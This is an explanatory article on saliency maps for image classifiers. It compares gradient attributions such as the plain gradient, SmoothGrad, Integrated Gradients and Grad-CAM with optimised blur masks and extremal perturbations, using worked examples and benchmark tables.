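# Saliency maps from optimised blur masks, and why they can disagree with gradient attributions

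## Image classifiers, gradients and masks

A saliency map is an image-sized map of how much each pixel or region of a picture matters to one output of an image classifier. Researchers use these maps to find out what a trained neural network relies on, such as whether a network that labels photographs of flutes responds to the instrument or to the way the player holds their hands. One of the two main families of methods uses derivatives of the network's output. The other edits the picture, for instance by blurring part of it, and records how the output changes. The two can mark different regions for the same picture and network.

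*Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation* (Fong and Vedaldi, 2017) opens with an example of the second family. GoogLeNet, an image classifier, gave a photograph of a flute player a probability of 0.9973 for the class "flute". An automatic search then found a small region to blur, which reduced the probability to 0.0007 even though the rest of the photograph stayed sharp. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) remarks that a person looking at the blurred picture would still know what the player is holding.

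### Scores and probabilities

A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels reaches the network as 150,528 numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel. The last layer of the network turns them into one class score per class, S_c for class c, which many papers call the logit. A score can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function converts the scores into class probabilities, which lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1:

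P_c = exp(S_c) / Σ_k exp(S_k)

Suppose a classifier has three classes and gives a picture the scores 4 for flute, 2 for oboe and 1 for microphone. The exponentials of these scores are 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, which sum to 64.7, so the probabilities are 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. Now suppose an edit to the picture raises only the oboe's score, to 6. The flute's probability drops to about 0.12, although its score is still 4.

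A class probability can fall because evidence for the class has gone or because evidence for a rival has appeared. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) faced the same ambiguity in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* when generating artificial images that a network would rate highly for a given class. They maximised the class score rather than the probability, because an optimiser can raise the probability merely by lowering the other classes' scores. Maximising the probability instead gave less clear images. *Interpreting Undesirable Pixels for Image Classification on Black-Box Models* (2019), which looks for pixels whose blurring raises a class probability, notes the same ambiguity.

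Fong and Vedaldi's figures for the flute are probabilities. They imply that the flute's exponentiated score, relative to the sum of all the others, shrank by a factor of about 500,000. The two probabilities do not show how much of that drop came from a lower flute score and how much from higher scores for other classes.

### The gradient as a linear description

Take any single output f, either a score or a probability, and an original image x₀. The gradient ∇f(x₀) is the list of partial derivatives of f at that image, one for each input number. Each entry is the rate at which the output changes when that number alone changes by a tiny amount. Backpropagation, the procedure that also drives the training of neural networks, computes the whole list in one backward pass. The first-order Taylor expansion then uses the list to predict the output for another image x:

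f(x) ≈ f(x₀) + ∇f(x₀)·(x − x₀)

The dot product multiplies each input's change by its derivative and adds up the products. This assumes that halving a change halves its effect, and that changing two pixels together has exactly the sum of their separate effects. Both assumptions are nearly true for small enough changes to the inputs of a smooth function, but they may not hold for a large change, such as blurring away a flute.

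Simonyan and colleagues based their saliency map on this expansion. They start from a classifier that really is linear, S_c(x) = w·x + b, where the size of each weight in w shows how much the matching pixel counts. A deep network is far from linear, so they replace it by its Taylor approximation around x₀ and treat the derivative as if it were w. For a colour image, the value of the map at pixel u is the largest absolute derivative among its colour channels:

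M(u) = max over channels of |∂S_c/∂x(u)|

This is the plain gradient map. It is a linear description of the model, because its values are the sizes of the coefficients of the linear function that has the same value and slope as the network at x₀. A high value marks a pixel where a very small change would move the score a lot.

Simonyan and colleagues expected such pixels to lie on the object, and there is some evidence that they often do. They used the maps to seed a segmentation and entered the result in the localisation part of the 2013 ImageNet challenge, with a top-5 error of 46.4% compared with the winner's 29.9%. Their network was trained on class labels alone, without object positions. This is decent evidence that the gradient carries information about where objects are, though a map can highlight an object without showing what the network used to classify it.

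Fong and Vedaldi object to reading the gradient as saliency. The problem is clearest in an exactly linear classifier, whose gradient is the weight vector w for every image, so the map is the same for a flute player and a blank wall. They think the problem is smaller in deep networks but still present, and that it could explain why plain gradient maps look diffuse, with strong values in regions where a person sees nothing relevant. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) point out in *SmoothGrad* that a scattered map might instead correctly describe a network that depends on scattered pixels.

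### Four other maps that use gradients

Gradient times input multiplies each derivative by the input value it belongs to:

R_i = x_i · ∂S_c/∂x_i

*Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) uses an investment example to motivate multiplying the gradient by the input. Capital after ten years equals 1.05 times the first investment plus 10 times the second. The gradient, (1.05, 10), shows an investor where to put the next dollar. But if the investor put 100,000 dollars into the first and 1,000 into the second, the first accounts for 105,000 of the final 115,000 dollars. Multiplying the gradient by the input gives each investment's contribution to the total, which reverses the ranking. For a deep network, the product is an extrapolation. It estimates what a pixel would contribute, relative to a value of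 zero, if the slope at x₀ stayed constant down to zero. Smilkov and colleagues note that when software stores black as 0, the map can never mark a black ball on a white background, even if the classifier depends only on the ball.

SmoothGrad averages the plain gradient over n noisy copies of the image:

M̂(x₀) = (1/n) Σ_j ∂S_c/∂x at (x₀ + ε_j), with each ε_j drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ

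Smilkov and colleagues averaged gradients because the gradient at one exact point depends partly on where that point happens to lie. They tracked the derivatives for a single pixel along a very short line between two images that look identical to a person, and the network classified every image along the line correctly. The derivatives still changed strongly, even as a fraction of the largest derivative in the image. Noise of 10 to 20% of the image's range gave the best-looking maps, judged only by eye, and using more than 50 noisy copies made little further difference. The average of the gradients is also the gradient of an averaged function, so SmoothGrad is still a linear description, but of a smoothed version of the network.

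Integrated Gradients covers more ground. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, choose a baseline x′, an image that stands for the absence of information, such as an all-black one. They then average the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the image:

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

In practice, 20 to 300 gradient evaluations along the line approximate the integral. The attributions add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. A one-variable example shows why it helps to use gradients along the whole path. Let f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU(z) is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. This function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, and so is gradient times input, even though the output is 1 there and 0 at x = 0. Along the path from 0 to 2, the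 slope is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second. The attribution is the average slope, ½, times the distance, 2, which gives 1, the whole change in the output. The path doesn't have to be a straight line. According to *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025), other paths keep the same formal guarantees, except possibly symmetry, which requires that two inputs with interchangeable roles and equal values receive equal attributions.

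Grad-CAM takes its derivatives inside the network. A convolutional layer slides many small filters across its input, and each filter k produces a grid of responses, the feature map A^k. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, usually take the last convolutional layer. They average the derivative of the class score over all Z cells of each feature map, and use the averages as weights:

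α_k = (1/Z) Σ_ij ∂S_c/∂A^k_ij

L = ReLU(Σ_k α_k A^k)

With two feature maps of weights 0.5 and −0.2, a cell with responses 4 and 3 gets 2.0 − 0.6 = 1.4. A cell with responses 1 and 5 gets 0.5 − 1.0 = −0.5, which the ReLU sets to zero so that the method keeps only evidence in favour of the class. The map is coarse, at 14 by 14 cells for VGG and AlexNet. Selvaraju and colleagues describe the weights as a partial linearisation, because the map uses the actual responses produced by the layers before the chosen one but approximates the layers after it by their slope at this image.

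The five gradient-based maps do not all take derivatives at the same points, which matters when comparing them with masks. The plain gradient and gradient times input take every derivative at x₀, and Grad-CAM does the same for the later part of the network. SmoothGrad uses points sampled around x₀. Integrated Gradients uses points along the path from the baseline to x₀, so it can register a rise in the output that ends long before x₀. If a mask disagrees with the plain gradient, a likely reason is that the gradient is a linear approximation at a single point. This explanation does not apply in the same form to a disagreement with Integrated Gradients.

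Ancona and colleagues class gradient times input as a "global" method because it estimates the effect of a large change, setting a feature to zero. The label fits what the method estimates, but it can be confusing because the method still calculates that effect from the slope at x₀.

### Masks, fills and Gaussian blur

A mask gives each pixel u a number m(u) between 0 and 1. Where m(u) = 1 the pixel keeps its original value, and where m(u) = 0 something else replaces it completely. That something else is the fill. If b is an image made of fill, the edited picture is

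x_m(u) = m(u)·x₀(u) + (1 − m(u))·b(u)

Fong and Vedaldi consider three fills: a constant average colour, random noise drawn separately for each pixel, and a blurred version of the picture. They usually use blur.

Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings. The weight of a neighbour at distance d is proportional to exp(−d²/2σ²), so the standard deviation σ sets how far the average reaches. Fong and Vedaldi use σ = 10 pixels for a fully blurred region. A neighbour 10 pixels away then has 61% of the centre pixel's weight, one 20 pixels away has 14%, and one 30 pixels away has 1%. Fine structure such as the edges and keys of a flute vanishes, while broad areas of colour and brightness remain. Blur is attractive because it mostly removes information. A flat grey rectangle would also remove the flute, but it would add four sharp edges that the network may respond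 to.

A mask can partially blur an image in two ways. *Interpreting Undesirable Pixels for Image Classification on Black-Box Models* mixes the original with one blurred copy, as in the formula above. Fong and Vedaldi vary the width of the blur from pixel to pixel. Their printed formula gives the width as σ₀·m(u), which would blur most where m(u) = 1. Since 1 means "keep" everywhere else in their paper, the width should be σ₀(1 − m(u)). With that correction, the two methods agree where the mask is 0 or 1. At 0.5, the mixture shows a faint sharp image over a blurred one, while the variable-width method produces an even, moderate blur with σ = 5.

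Masks and gradients are closely related. In the mixing formula, the derivative of the output with respect to m(u), taken where the mask keeps everything, is the gradient at u times (x₀(u) − b(u)), summed over the colour channels. (With variable-width blur, this derivative is zero because a very narrow blur changes a pixel only in proportion to σ².) If the fill in the mixing formula is zero, the derivative becomes gradient times input, which is how Fong and Vedaldi derive that method. Gradient times input is therefore a first-order estimate of the effect of fading a pixel to zero.

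If every pixel has the same mask value α, raising α from 0 to 1 moves the edited picture along the same straight line that Integrated Gradients uses, with the fill as the baseline. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of such methods, lists a blurred image among the common baselines, along with all zeros and the average input. A mask search can leave that line by blurring some pixels more than others. It tries to lower the class probability with as little blur as possible, so it can blur the flute completely and the background not at all.

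### Sensitivity, necessity and sufficiency

People use saliency maps to answer at least three questions. The first is which pixels would change the output if they changed slightly, which the plain gradient measures directly. The second is which region, if removed, would make the class probability collapse. The third is which region would keep the class probability high if everything else were removed. Fong and Vedaldi treat the second and third questions separately, searching for the smallest region to delete and the smallest region to preserve.

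The word "smallest" is essential in both, because blurring the entire photograph also destroys the flute's probability and keeping the entire photograph also preserves it, and neither fact is informative. *Explaining by Removing* (2020), a framework that covers many methods of this kind, treats lowering the probability while blurring only a small part of the image as the core of Fong and Vedaldi's method. Their flute result shows that the region is necessary when blur is the fill, since GoogLeNet no longer assigns the class with the region blurred and the rest intact. Testing whether the flute alone, on a blurred background, would restore the probability to 0.9973 requires a separate experiment.

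Two small functions show how much the answers can differ. Let a and b represent two pieces of evidence in a picture, each equal to 1 when present and 0 when removed. The first function gives full output when either piece is present. It is the flat-topped function of Sundararajan and colleagues with x = a + b. The second function gives output only when both pieces are present.

| With a = b = 1 | min(1, a + b) | max(0, a + b − 1) |
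|---|---|---|
| Output | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient for each piece | 0 | 1 |
| Integrated Gradients for each piece, baseline (0, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Output after removing one piece | 1 | 0 |
| Output after removing both | 0 | 0 |

In the first column, either piece is sufficient on its own, so neither is necessary while the other is present. In the second, both pieces are necessary. The gradient is zero in the first column, which is correct for small changes but doesn't mean the evidence is irrelevant. Integrated Gradients divides the output between the pieces and gives each 0.5 in both columns, so it doesn't show whether one piece can replace the other or both are needed. Only the removals show this, because they test each piece separately and then both together.

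In *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, Koenen and Wright (2024) argue that much of the disagreement among attribution methods comes from differences of this sort more than from differences in quality. They trained a network on 2,000 simulated cases in which one input, with an average value of 2, adds its own value to the outcome. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad gave that input about 1 whatever its value, because they measure sensitivity. Gradient times input gave values centred near 2. Integrated Gradients, with the average input as its baseline, gave values centred near zero, because a typical value adds nothing beyond the average. All of these results correctly describe the same network. The simulation used only a few columns of tabular data, whereas in images neighbouring pixels depend on one another and the choice of baseline is much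 harder to justify.

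## Finding the smallest blur that removes a class

Fong and Vedaldi turn the search for a necessary region into an optimisation problem. Each possible mask produces an edited picture, and the mask's loss is low when the class probability is low and most of the picture is intact. They use gradient descent to search for the mask with the lowest loss, and that mask is the saliency map.

### Three ways to delete a pixel

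Let Φ(x₀; m) be the edited picture. With a constant or noise fill, it follows the earlier mixing formula, where b(u) is an average colour for the constant fill and a separate draw from a normal distribution at each pixel for the noise fill. With blur, pixel u becomes a Gaussian-weighted average of its surroundings, with standard deviation σ₀·(1 − m(u)), where σ₀ is the maximum of 10 pixels.

This blur width corrects the printed σ₀·m(u), which would make the problem trivial. A mask of all ones would blur the entire picture at full strength but incur no penalty, because the penalty treats all ones as removing nothing. *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi, 2019) confirms the correction by writing the width with 1 − m(u). *Explaining by Removing* repeats the printed version, so anyone implementing the method from the formula should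 check whether it uses m(u) or 1 − m(u).

Many implementations use a fixed blur width. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (Agarwal and Nguyen, 2019) mixes the original image with a single copy blurred at σ = 10, and *Interpretability of Machine Learning Methods Applied to Neuroimaging* (2022) presents this kind of mixture as the method's general form. The documentation for the trw software library lists the single blurred copy as a deviation from the 2017 paper, made for speed. Results from these versions are good evidence about optimised blur masks in general, but they may differ in detail from those of the 2017 method.

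As a compromise, Facebook's *Source code for torchray.attribution.extremal_perturbation*, which accompanies the 2019 paper, prepares eight copies of the picture with blur widths from 20 pixels down to 0, and interpolates between the two nearest copies at each pixel. Near m = 1, these are the two sharpest copies, with widths of 0 and about 2.9 pixels, so a pixel changes in proportion to 1 − m(u). The derivative at m = 1 is therefore generally nonzero, whereas with exact variable-width blur it is zero. This affects any search that starts from the intact picture.

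### Deletion and preservation

The deletion objective is

m* = argmin over m of λ‖1 − m‖₁ + f_c(Φ(x₀; m))

where f_c is the probability of the class in question. The norm ‖1 − m‖₁ adds up how much the mask removes at each position, and λ is the price per unit removed. Ideally the mask would contain only zeros and ones and the price would apply to a count of removed pixels, but gradient descent needs quantities that change smoothly. *Explaining by Removing* describes the continuous mask and the ℓ1 norm as stand-ins for that binary version.

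The "smallest" mask is therefore the one that minimises the objective for a chosen λ, the weight on the amount removed. Suppose one mask removes 100 units and leaves a probability of 0.05, while another removes 300 units and leaves 0.01. At λ = 0.0001 the totals are 0.06 and 0.04, so the larger mask is preferred. At λ = 0.001 they are 0.15 and 0.31, so the smaller mask is preferred. Fong and colleagues later criticised the 2017 objective because area, smoothness and the network's response have no common unit, so different weights give different masks with no clear way to compare them. They fixed the area in advance instead.

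The preservation objective charges for what stays:

m* = argmin over m of λ‖m‖₁ − f_c(Φ(x₀; m))

Deletion and preservation masks can mark different regions. The earlier examples had two pieces of evidence, a mask limited to 0 and 1, and a small penalty on mask area. In that setting, if either piece is enough for the network, deletion has to remove both, while preservation keeps only one. If the network needs both, deletion removes only one and preservation has to keep both. When a mask needs to mark only one piece, two masks score equally well, and the search returns one without indicating that the other exists. In a photograph of two dogs, the deletion mask could well cover both animals and the preservation mask only one.

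The preservation objective also rewards raising the probability above its original value. The flute's probability of 0.9973 can barely rise, but a low starting probability can rise a lot. In Fong and Vedaldi's *Supplementary Materials for "Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation"*, deletion gives better-looking maps than preservation, judged by eye on a dozen or so pictures. They suggest that a picture always contains some evidence to delete, whereas weak evidence in a difficult picture is hard to amplify without creating artefacts. A few of their preservation masks also suffered from numerical instability.

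Blur limits both the deletion and preservation objectives. Agarwal and Nguyen fully blurred 2,000 ImageNet photographs that a ResNet-50 classifier had labelled correctly. The average probability of the correct class was still 0.3198, compared with 0.001 for random guessing. For many of these photographs, no deletion mask can bring the probability close to zero, and a preservation mask can be very small because the blurred surroundings already supply part of the evidence.

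### The search, step by step

On its own, the deletion objective often produces artefacts, such as swirls that the mask adds along the rim of an espresso cup. Fong and Vedaldi therefore optimise a longer objective:

min over m of λ₁‖1 − m‖₁ + λ₂ Σ_u ‖∇m(u)‖_β^β + E_τ[f_c(Φ(x₀(· − τ); M))]

Here m is a coarse 28 by 28 grid of values, M is the full-size mask made from it, τ is a small random shift of the picture, and E_τ is the average over such shifts. The settings are λ₁ = 10⁻⁴, λ₂ = 10⁻² and β = 3.

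Fong and Vedaldi tried starting the search from random values and from masks set entirely to 0, 0.5 or 1, but got the best results from a disc in the centre of the picture. They tried radii from 0 to 175 pixels in steps of 5 and chose the smallest disc whose blurring produced at least 99% of the drop from blurring the whole picture. If no disc did, the search started with everything blurred. They softened the disc's edge with a Gaussian of σ = 10, so that the edge didn't trigger an artefact, and shrank the result to the 28 by 28 grid.

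The 99% is a share of the drop in class score that blurring the whole picture causes. If full blur lowers the score from 0.95 to 0.32, a disc that lowers it to 0.326 qualifies. Because the search starts with a disc that already suppresses the class, it mostly has to remove blur from the parts of the disc that don't matter. This starting point also assumes that the object is near the middle of the picture.

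Each of the 300 iterations then runs as follows:

1. Enlarge the grid eight times in each direction, to 224 by 224, and smooth it with a Gaussian of σ = 5 pixels. With only 784 free values the mask can't trace fine patterns, and the smoothing removes the hard corners of the enlarged cells.
2. Shift the picture relative to the mask by a random whole number of pixels from 0 to 3. A pattern that works only when it lines up exactly with certain pixels loses its effect.
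3. Blur the picture according to the mask, run the network and read the class probability.
4. Backpropagate from the probability to the 784 grid values, and add the slopes of the two penalties.
5. Update the grid with Adam, a form of gradient descent that scales each value's step by the recent size of its own gradients, at a learning rate of 0.1. Clip the results to lie between 0 and 1.

A plain gradient map needs one backward pass, so the mask costs about 300 times as much.

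The second term of the objective, the total-variation penalty, raises the differences between each cell and its neighbours to the power β and adds them up, which discourages ragged or scattered masks. With β = 3 it also discourages steep edges. A jump from 0 to 1 between neighbouring cells adds 1 to the penalty before weighting, but four steps of 0.25 add only 4 × 0.25³ = 0.0625. With β = 1, both would add 1.

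The weights show how strong this preference is. If we take the formula as printed and compute both penalties on the 28 by 28 grid, blurring the entire picture gives a penalty of 784 × 0.0001 = 0.078, because a uniform mask has no jumps. Fully blurring one isolated cell creates four jumps and gives a penalty of just over 0.04, so two isolated cells carry a larger penalty than the whole picture. The resulting masks are smooth blobs. This is a sensible defence against artefacts, but the method would therefore have trouble with a network that depends on a few small, separate details.

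The choice of these settings affects the map. In *SAM*, Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) tested how existing attribution methods respond to such choices and found many so sensitive that changing the random seed could change the explanation. Average accuracy over a dataset did not reveal the problem. Agarwal and Nguyen call the 2017 mask method highly sensitive to some of its settings, and built a variant that drops both penalties, the jitter and the fixed number of steps. Fong and Vedaldi chose their defaults for GoogLeNet and think this is why its masks look slightly better than those for AlexNet and VGG-16. The map from a single run is therefore fairly weak evidence about the exact outline of a region.

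### Iterated gradients

Fong and Vedaldi describe their procedure as "iterated gradients". Like the plain gradient map, it uses backpropagation to get information about the network, but it does so hundreds of times, each time on a different edited picture. Each step relies on a linear approximation at the current picture, but the sum of the steps is not linear because each step changes the picture used to compute the next gradient.

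A small example shows the effect. Let a and b be the mask values for two pieces of evidence, and let the output be a·b, so that the network needs both. With a price of 0.2 per unit removed, the objective is a·b + 0.2·(1 − a) + 0.2·(1 − b). Its slope is b − 0.2 with respect to a, and a − 0.2 with respect to b. Start from a = 0.6 and b = 0.5, and at each step subtract half the slope and clip to the range from 0 to 1:

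| Step | a | b | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.41 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.48 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

At first both values fall. Once b is below 0.2, removing more of a reduces the output by less than it adds to the penalty, so a rises back to 1. The final mask removes b completely and leaves a intact. At the intact picture, where a = b = 1, the mask gradient is 1 for both pieces, so a gradient map would give them equal weight. Both descriptions of this function are correct. The mask shows that removing one piece is enough, but which piece it removes depends entirely on the starting point. Starting at a = 0.5 and b = 0.6 would have removed a instead.

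Integrated Gradients takes gradients along a fixed line, whereas in the mask search each gradient determines where the next one is taken. The search can therefore keep one piece and drop the other, but the resulting mask can also depend on where the search starts.

### Checking the masks by blurring

Anyone can test a mask by blurring the region it marks and checking whether the class probability falls. Fong and Vedaldi ran this test on two photographs, using simple boxes. In one, GoogLeNet gave the class "pickup" a probability of 0.717. Contrastive excitation backprop, a method that traces a class's signal back through the network and subtracts a contrasting signal, had highlighted the truck's rear bumper. Blurring a box around the bumper raised the probability to 0.850. Blurring a box based on the optimised mask, which marked the upper half of the truck, reduced it to 0.018.

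The bumper result is a problem for reading the highlighted region as necessary evidence. It is less clear that the bumper counted against "pickup", because without the class scores, the rise could equally have come from a change in a rival class's score.

The other photograph shows a plate with chocolate sauce, a jar of it and a spoon. The mask marked the spoon. Blurring a box around the jar lowered the probability of "chocolate sauce" from 0.610 to 0.351, and blurring a box around the spoon lowered it to 0.015, so the jar mattered but the spoon mattered far more. Fong and Vedaldi suspected that spoons are more common than jars in ImageNet's chocolate-sauce pictures, and looking through some of them seemed to confirm it. They give no count, so their explanation of where the association came from is plausible but much less well supported than the network's dependence on the spoon in this picture.

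They then tested on a larger scale how small a blurred region could suppress a class. For each of seven kinds of map, they kept the pixels above a series of thresholds, drew the tightest box around them, blurred the box and measured the class probability. The optimised masks gave the smallest boxes on average for 80%, 90%, 95% and 99% suppression. Larger boxes were needed with the plain gradient, guided backprop (a modified gradient), Grad-CAM, two forms of excitation backprop, and occlusion (which slides a grey square across the picture). This result was likely, because only the mask search minimises area and probability together, and the test used the same blur and network as the search. Still, it confirms that the search generally works and that a gradient map is a poor guide to the smallest box to blur.

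Fong and Vedaldi also tested whether the masks depend on their exact soft shape or on the blur. They smoothed the masks, thresholded them into on-off regions and applied these to 5,000 ImageNet pictures, using blur, constant colour and noise in turn as the fill. As the regions grew, the class probability fell quickly with all three. This is decent evidence against artefacts specific to one fill. It would be stronger with a comparison against other regions of the same size, since deleting more of a picture tends to lower the probability wherever the deletion is.

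(The paper prints the normalised probability for these tests as (p − p₀)/(p₀ − p_b), where p₀ belongs to the original and p_b to the fully blurred picture. That expression runs from 0 to −1. The plotted values run between 0 and 1, so the intended formula is presumably (p − p_b)/(p₀ − p_b).)

### Eyes, feet and sunglasses

Researchers can also use maps for many pictures to test a general hypothesis about a network. Fong and Vedaldi noticed that animal masks seemed to mark faces more than feet. They took 3,558 ImageNet pictures from 76 animal classes, each with a known position for at least one eye and one foot, and averaged the mask in a 5 by 5 window around each of these points. A low mask value means the search removed that point. In all 76 classes, the average was lower at the eyes than at the feet.

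Fong and Vedaldi report that the value at the feet was 4.03 times the value at the eyes for small mammals and 3.70 times for dogs, but only 1.96 times for amphibians and reptiles. The ratio was 3.82 for tigers but only 1.07 for bison. The agreement across 76 classes makes chance an unlikely explanation. The position of the feet in the image is harder to rule out as an explanation, because feet are often near the edge of a photograph and the search starts from a disc in the centre. A comparison with other points at the same distance from the centre would have helped test this.

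The masks also suggested that a classifier can respond to an object even in pictures it misclassifies. GoogLeNet classified only 4 of 50 "sunglasses" validation pictures correctly, yet the masks marked glasses in most of them. In several of these pictures, the class probability was 0.003 or less before any blurring. Those masks therefore depend on very small differences, because the search could lower its objective by at most 0.003.

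Another experiment added adversarial noise to pictures. This noise is too faint for a person to notice, but it makes a network misclassify the picture. A separate classifier, given only the masks, distinguished altered pictures from clean ones with 93.6% accuracy, much higher than with other maps. Since the two kinds of picture look the same to a person, the masks must reflect something about the network's response beyond the position of the object. Applying the masks to 5,000 altered pictures also restored the network's original label in 40.64% of cases. This figure is harder to interpret because blur smooths away the noise itself.

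### Where simpler maps did better

Two standard tests measure whether a map marks the labelled object. In the localisation test, on about 50,000 ImageNet pictures, Fong and Vedaldi drew a box around the strongest part of each map and counted an error if it overlapped too little with the true box. They tried three ways of choosing that part: a cut-off on the map's values, a share of its total intensity ("energy") and a multiple of its mean. In the pointing game, on 20,721 pictures from the COCO dataset, a map scores when its highest point lies on an object of the named class. Pictures count as difficult when the class covers less than a quarter of the image and at least one other class is present.

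| Map | Localisation error, value cut-off (%) | Energy (%) | Mean (%) | Pointing, all (%) | Pointing, difficult (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre of the picture | – | – | – | 27.93 | 17.86 |
| Plain gradient | 46.0 | 43.9 | 41.7 | 36.40 | 28.21 |
| Grad-CAM | 48.1 | 48.0 | 47.5 | 41.10 | 30.59 |
| Excitation backprop | 46.1 | 38.7 | 39.0 | 41.78 | 32.73 |
| Contrastive excitation backprop | – | – | 57.0 | 50.95 | 41.99 |
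| Occlusion with a grey square | 51.2 | 49.4 | 48.6 | 44.50 | 36.45 |
| Occlusion with a blurred disc | – | – | – | 45.41 | 37.45 |
| Optimised mask, five classes | 44.0 | 43.1 | 43.2 | 37.49 | 30.64 |

The masks in the last row were made differently from those in the other experiments. To cover more of each object, Fong and Vedaldi minimised the probabilities of the network's top five classes together, with λ₁ = 10⁻³ and β = 2. Even so, the plain gradient had a lower error under the mean threshold, and its best error (41.7%) was lower than the mask's best (43.1%). With the default settings and a single class, they report mask errors of 48.4%, 46.1% and 46.0%, worse than the plain gradient under all three thresholds.

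The localisation test may not separate good maps from bad ones very well. Agarwal and Nguyen got an error of only 38.56% by always drawing the box around the whole picture. They used their 2,000 correctly classified photographs, so the number isn't directly comparable, but it suggests that a large box can score well without any information about the network.

On the pointing game the mask beat the plain gradient by about one percentage point and lost clearly to occlusion. The blurred-disc version is especially telling. It uses the same blur, but simply tries a disc 35 pixels wide at 784 positions, with no optimisation, and it scored nearly 8 points higher. Fong and Vedaldi conclude that blur and the smallest-region principle are sound even though their implementation "struggles on this task". That seems fair. (Their supplement gives single-class mask scores of 36.40% and 28.21%, identical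 to the plain gradient's in the main paper, which may be a copying error.)

Fong and Vedaldi had not expected to get the best score on either test, since a deletion mask is optimised to cover the smallest region that matters, which can be a dog's face or a spoon beside the sauce. This is a good reason not to treat a low score as proof that a map is wrong. The same reasoning applies to some of their own judgements, such as listing a mask that covers only a small part of a passenger car as a failure, when the network may have needed only that part.

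For small objects, however, the method often failed to produce a clear region. Fong and Vedaldi attribute this to the two penalties, which is consistent with the arithmetic above, where fully removing two isolated cells incurs a larger penalty than blurring the entire photograph.

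## Fixed areas, better search directions and learned masks

In Fong and Vedaldi's search, the size of the final region depends partly on the penalty weights. Gradient descent can stop at a local optimum, a mask that no small change improves even though a very different mask would have a lower loss. Fong and colleagues removed the area weight by fixing the area in advance. A group at Oregon State University kept the weights but changed the direction of each step so that the search would stop at local optima less often. Other researchers trained a second network to produce masks without a search.

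### Extremal perturbations

Fong and colleagues choose an area a, as a fraction of the picture, and look for the smooth mask of that area that keeps the output f as high as possible:

m_a = argmax f(Φ(x₀; m)) over smooth masks m with area a

They repeat this for several areas and take the smallest one whose mask reaches a threshold f₀:

a* = min{a : f(Φ(x₀; m_a)) ≥ f₀}

The mask at a* is the extremal perturbation. In most of the experiments, f is the class score of VGG16, the threshold is the score of the unedited picture, and the areas are 5, 10, 20, 40, 60 and 80%. Because f is the class score, a mask can't reach the threshold merely by lowering the scores of rival classes.

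Keeping a small region and blurring the rest can give a higher score than the whole picture, as happened with the best 15% of a photograph of a porcupine. When the best 20% was blurred instead, the score fell to about the level of a fully blurred picture. Each mask takes 1,600 steps, so the six areas take 9,600, compared with 300 for the 2017 method.

Fixing the area of a soft mask takes some care. A mask with the value 0.2 everywhere has a total area of 20% but doesn't select anything. Fong and colleagues therefore sort the mask values from lowest to highest and compare them with a template r_a, which has the right number of zeros followed by the right number of ones:

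R_a(m) = ‖sort(m) − r_a‖²

With five pixels and a target area of 40%, the template is (0, 0, 0, 1, 1). The mask (0.9, 0.1, 0.6, 0, 0.4) adds up to 2, the right total. Sorted, it is (0, 0.1, 0.4, 0.6, 0.9), and the loss is 0 + 0.01 + 0.16 + 0.16 + 0.01 = 0.34. The loss is zero only if the mask has two ones and three zeros, but the ones can be at any two pixels. The loss still needs a weight, but Fong and colleagues make the weight so large that the loss acts almost like a hard constraint. They start at 300 and double it twice during the search.

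In this example, the loss pushes the 0.6 up and the 0.4 down regardless of what those pixels show. Pixels that happen to have higher mask values early in the search might therefore stay in the mask as the weight grows, which is one way the search could settle on a poor region.

Smoothness comes from the way they build the mask. The search adjusts a small auxiliary mask m̄, and a kernel k spreads each of its values over the surrounding pixels:

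m(u) = max over v of k(u − v)·m̄(v)

Suppose the kernel is 1 at the centre, 0.5 one pixel away and 0 beyond that. Ordinary smoothing, which takes a weighted average, turns (0, 0, 1, 0, 0) into (0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.25, 0), so no pixel keeps its full value. The maximum gives (0, 0.5, 1, 0.5, 0). The peak survives, and Fong and colleagues prove that the mask never changes faster than the kernel does. Because an exact maximum sends a gradient only to the winning position, they use a soft version that spreads the gradient over several positions. (The printed kernel, exp(max{0, z − 1}²/4), grows with distance z. They describe it as flat in the centre and then decaying, so the exponent presumably lacks a minus sign.)

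### How well fixed areas work

Fong and colleagues ran the pointing game on the PASCAL VOC and COCO datasets with two networks. The table gives the percentage of hits over all pictures. RISE, one of the comparison methods, averages thousands of random masks, weighting each by the network's output on the masked picture.

| Map | VOC, VGG16 | VOC, ResNet-50 | COCO, VGG16 | COCO, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
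| Centre of the picture | 69.6 | 69.6 | 27.8 | 27.8 |
| Plain gradient | 76.3 | 72.3 | 37.7 | 35.0 |
| Contrastive excitation backprop | 79.9 | 90.7 | 49.7 | 58.5 |
| RISE | 86.9 | 86.4 | 50.8 | 54.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 86.6 | 90.4 | 54.2 | 57.3 |
| Extremal perturbations | 88.0 | 88.9 | 51.5 | 56.5 |

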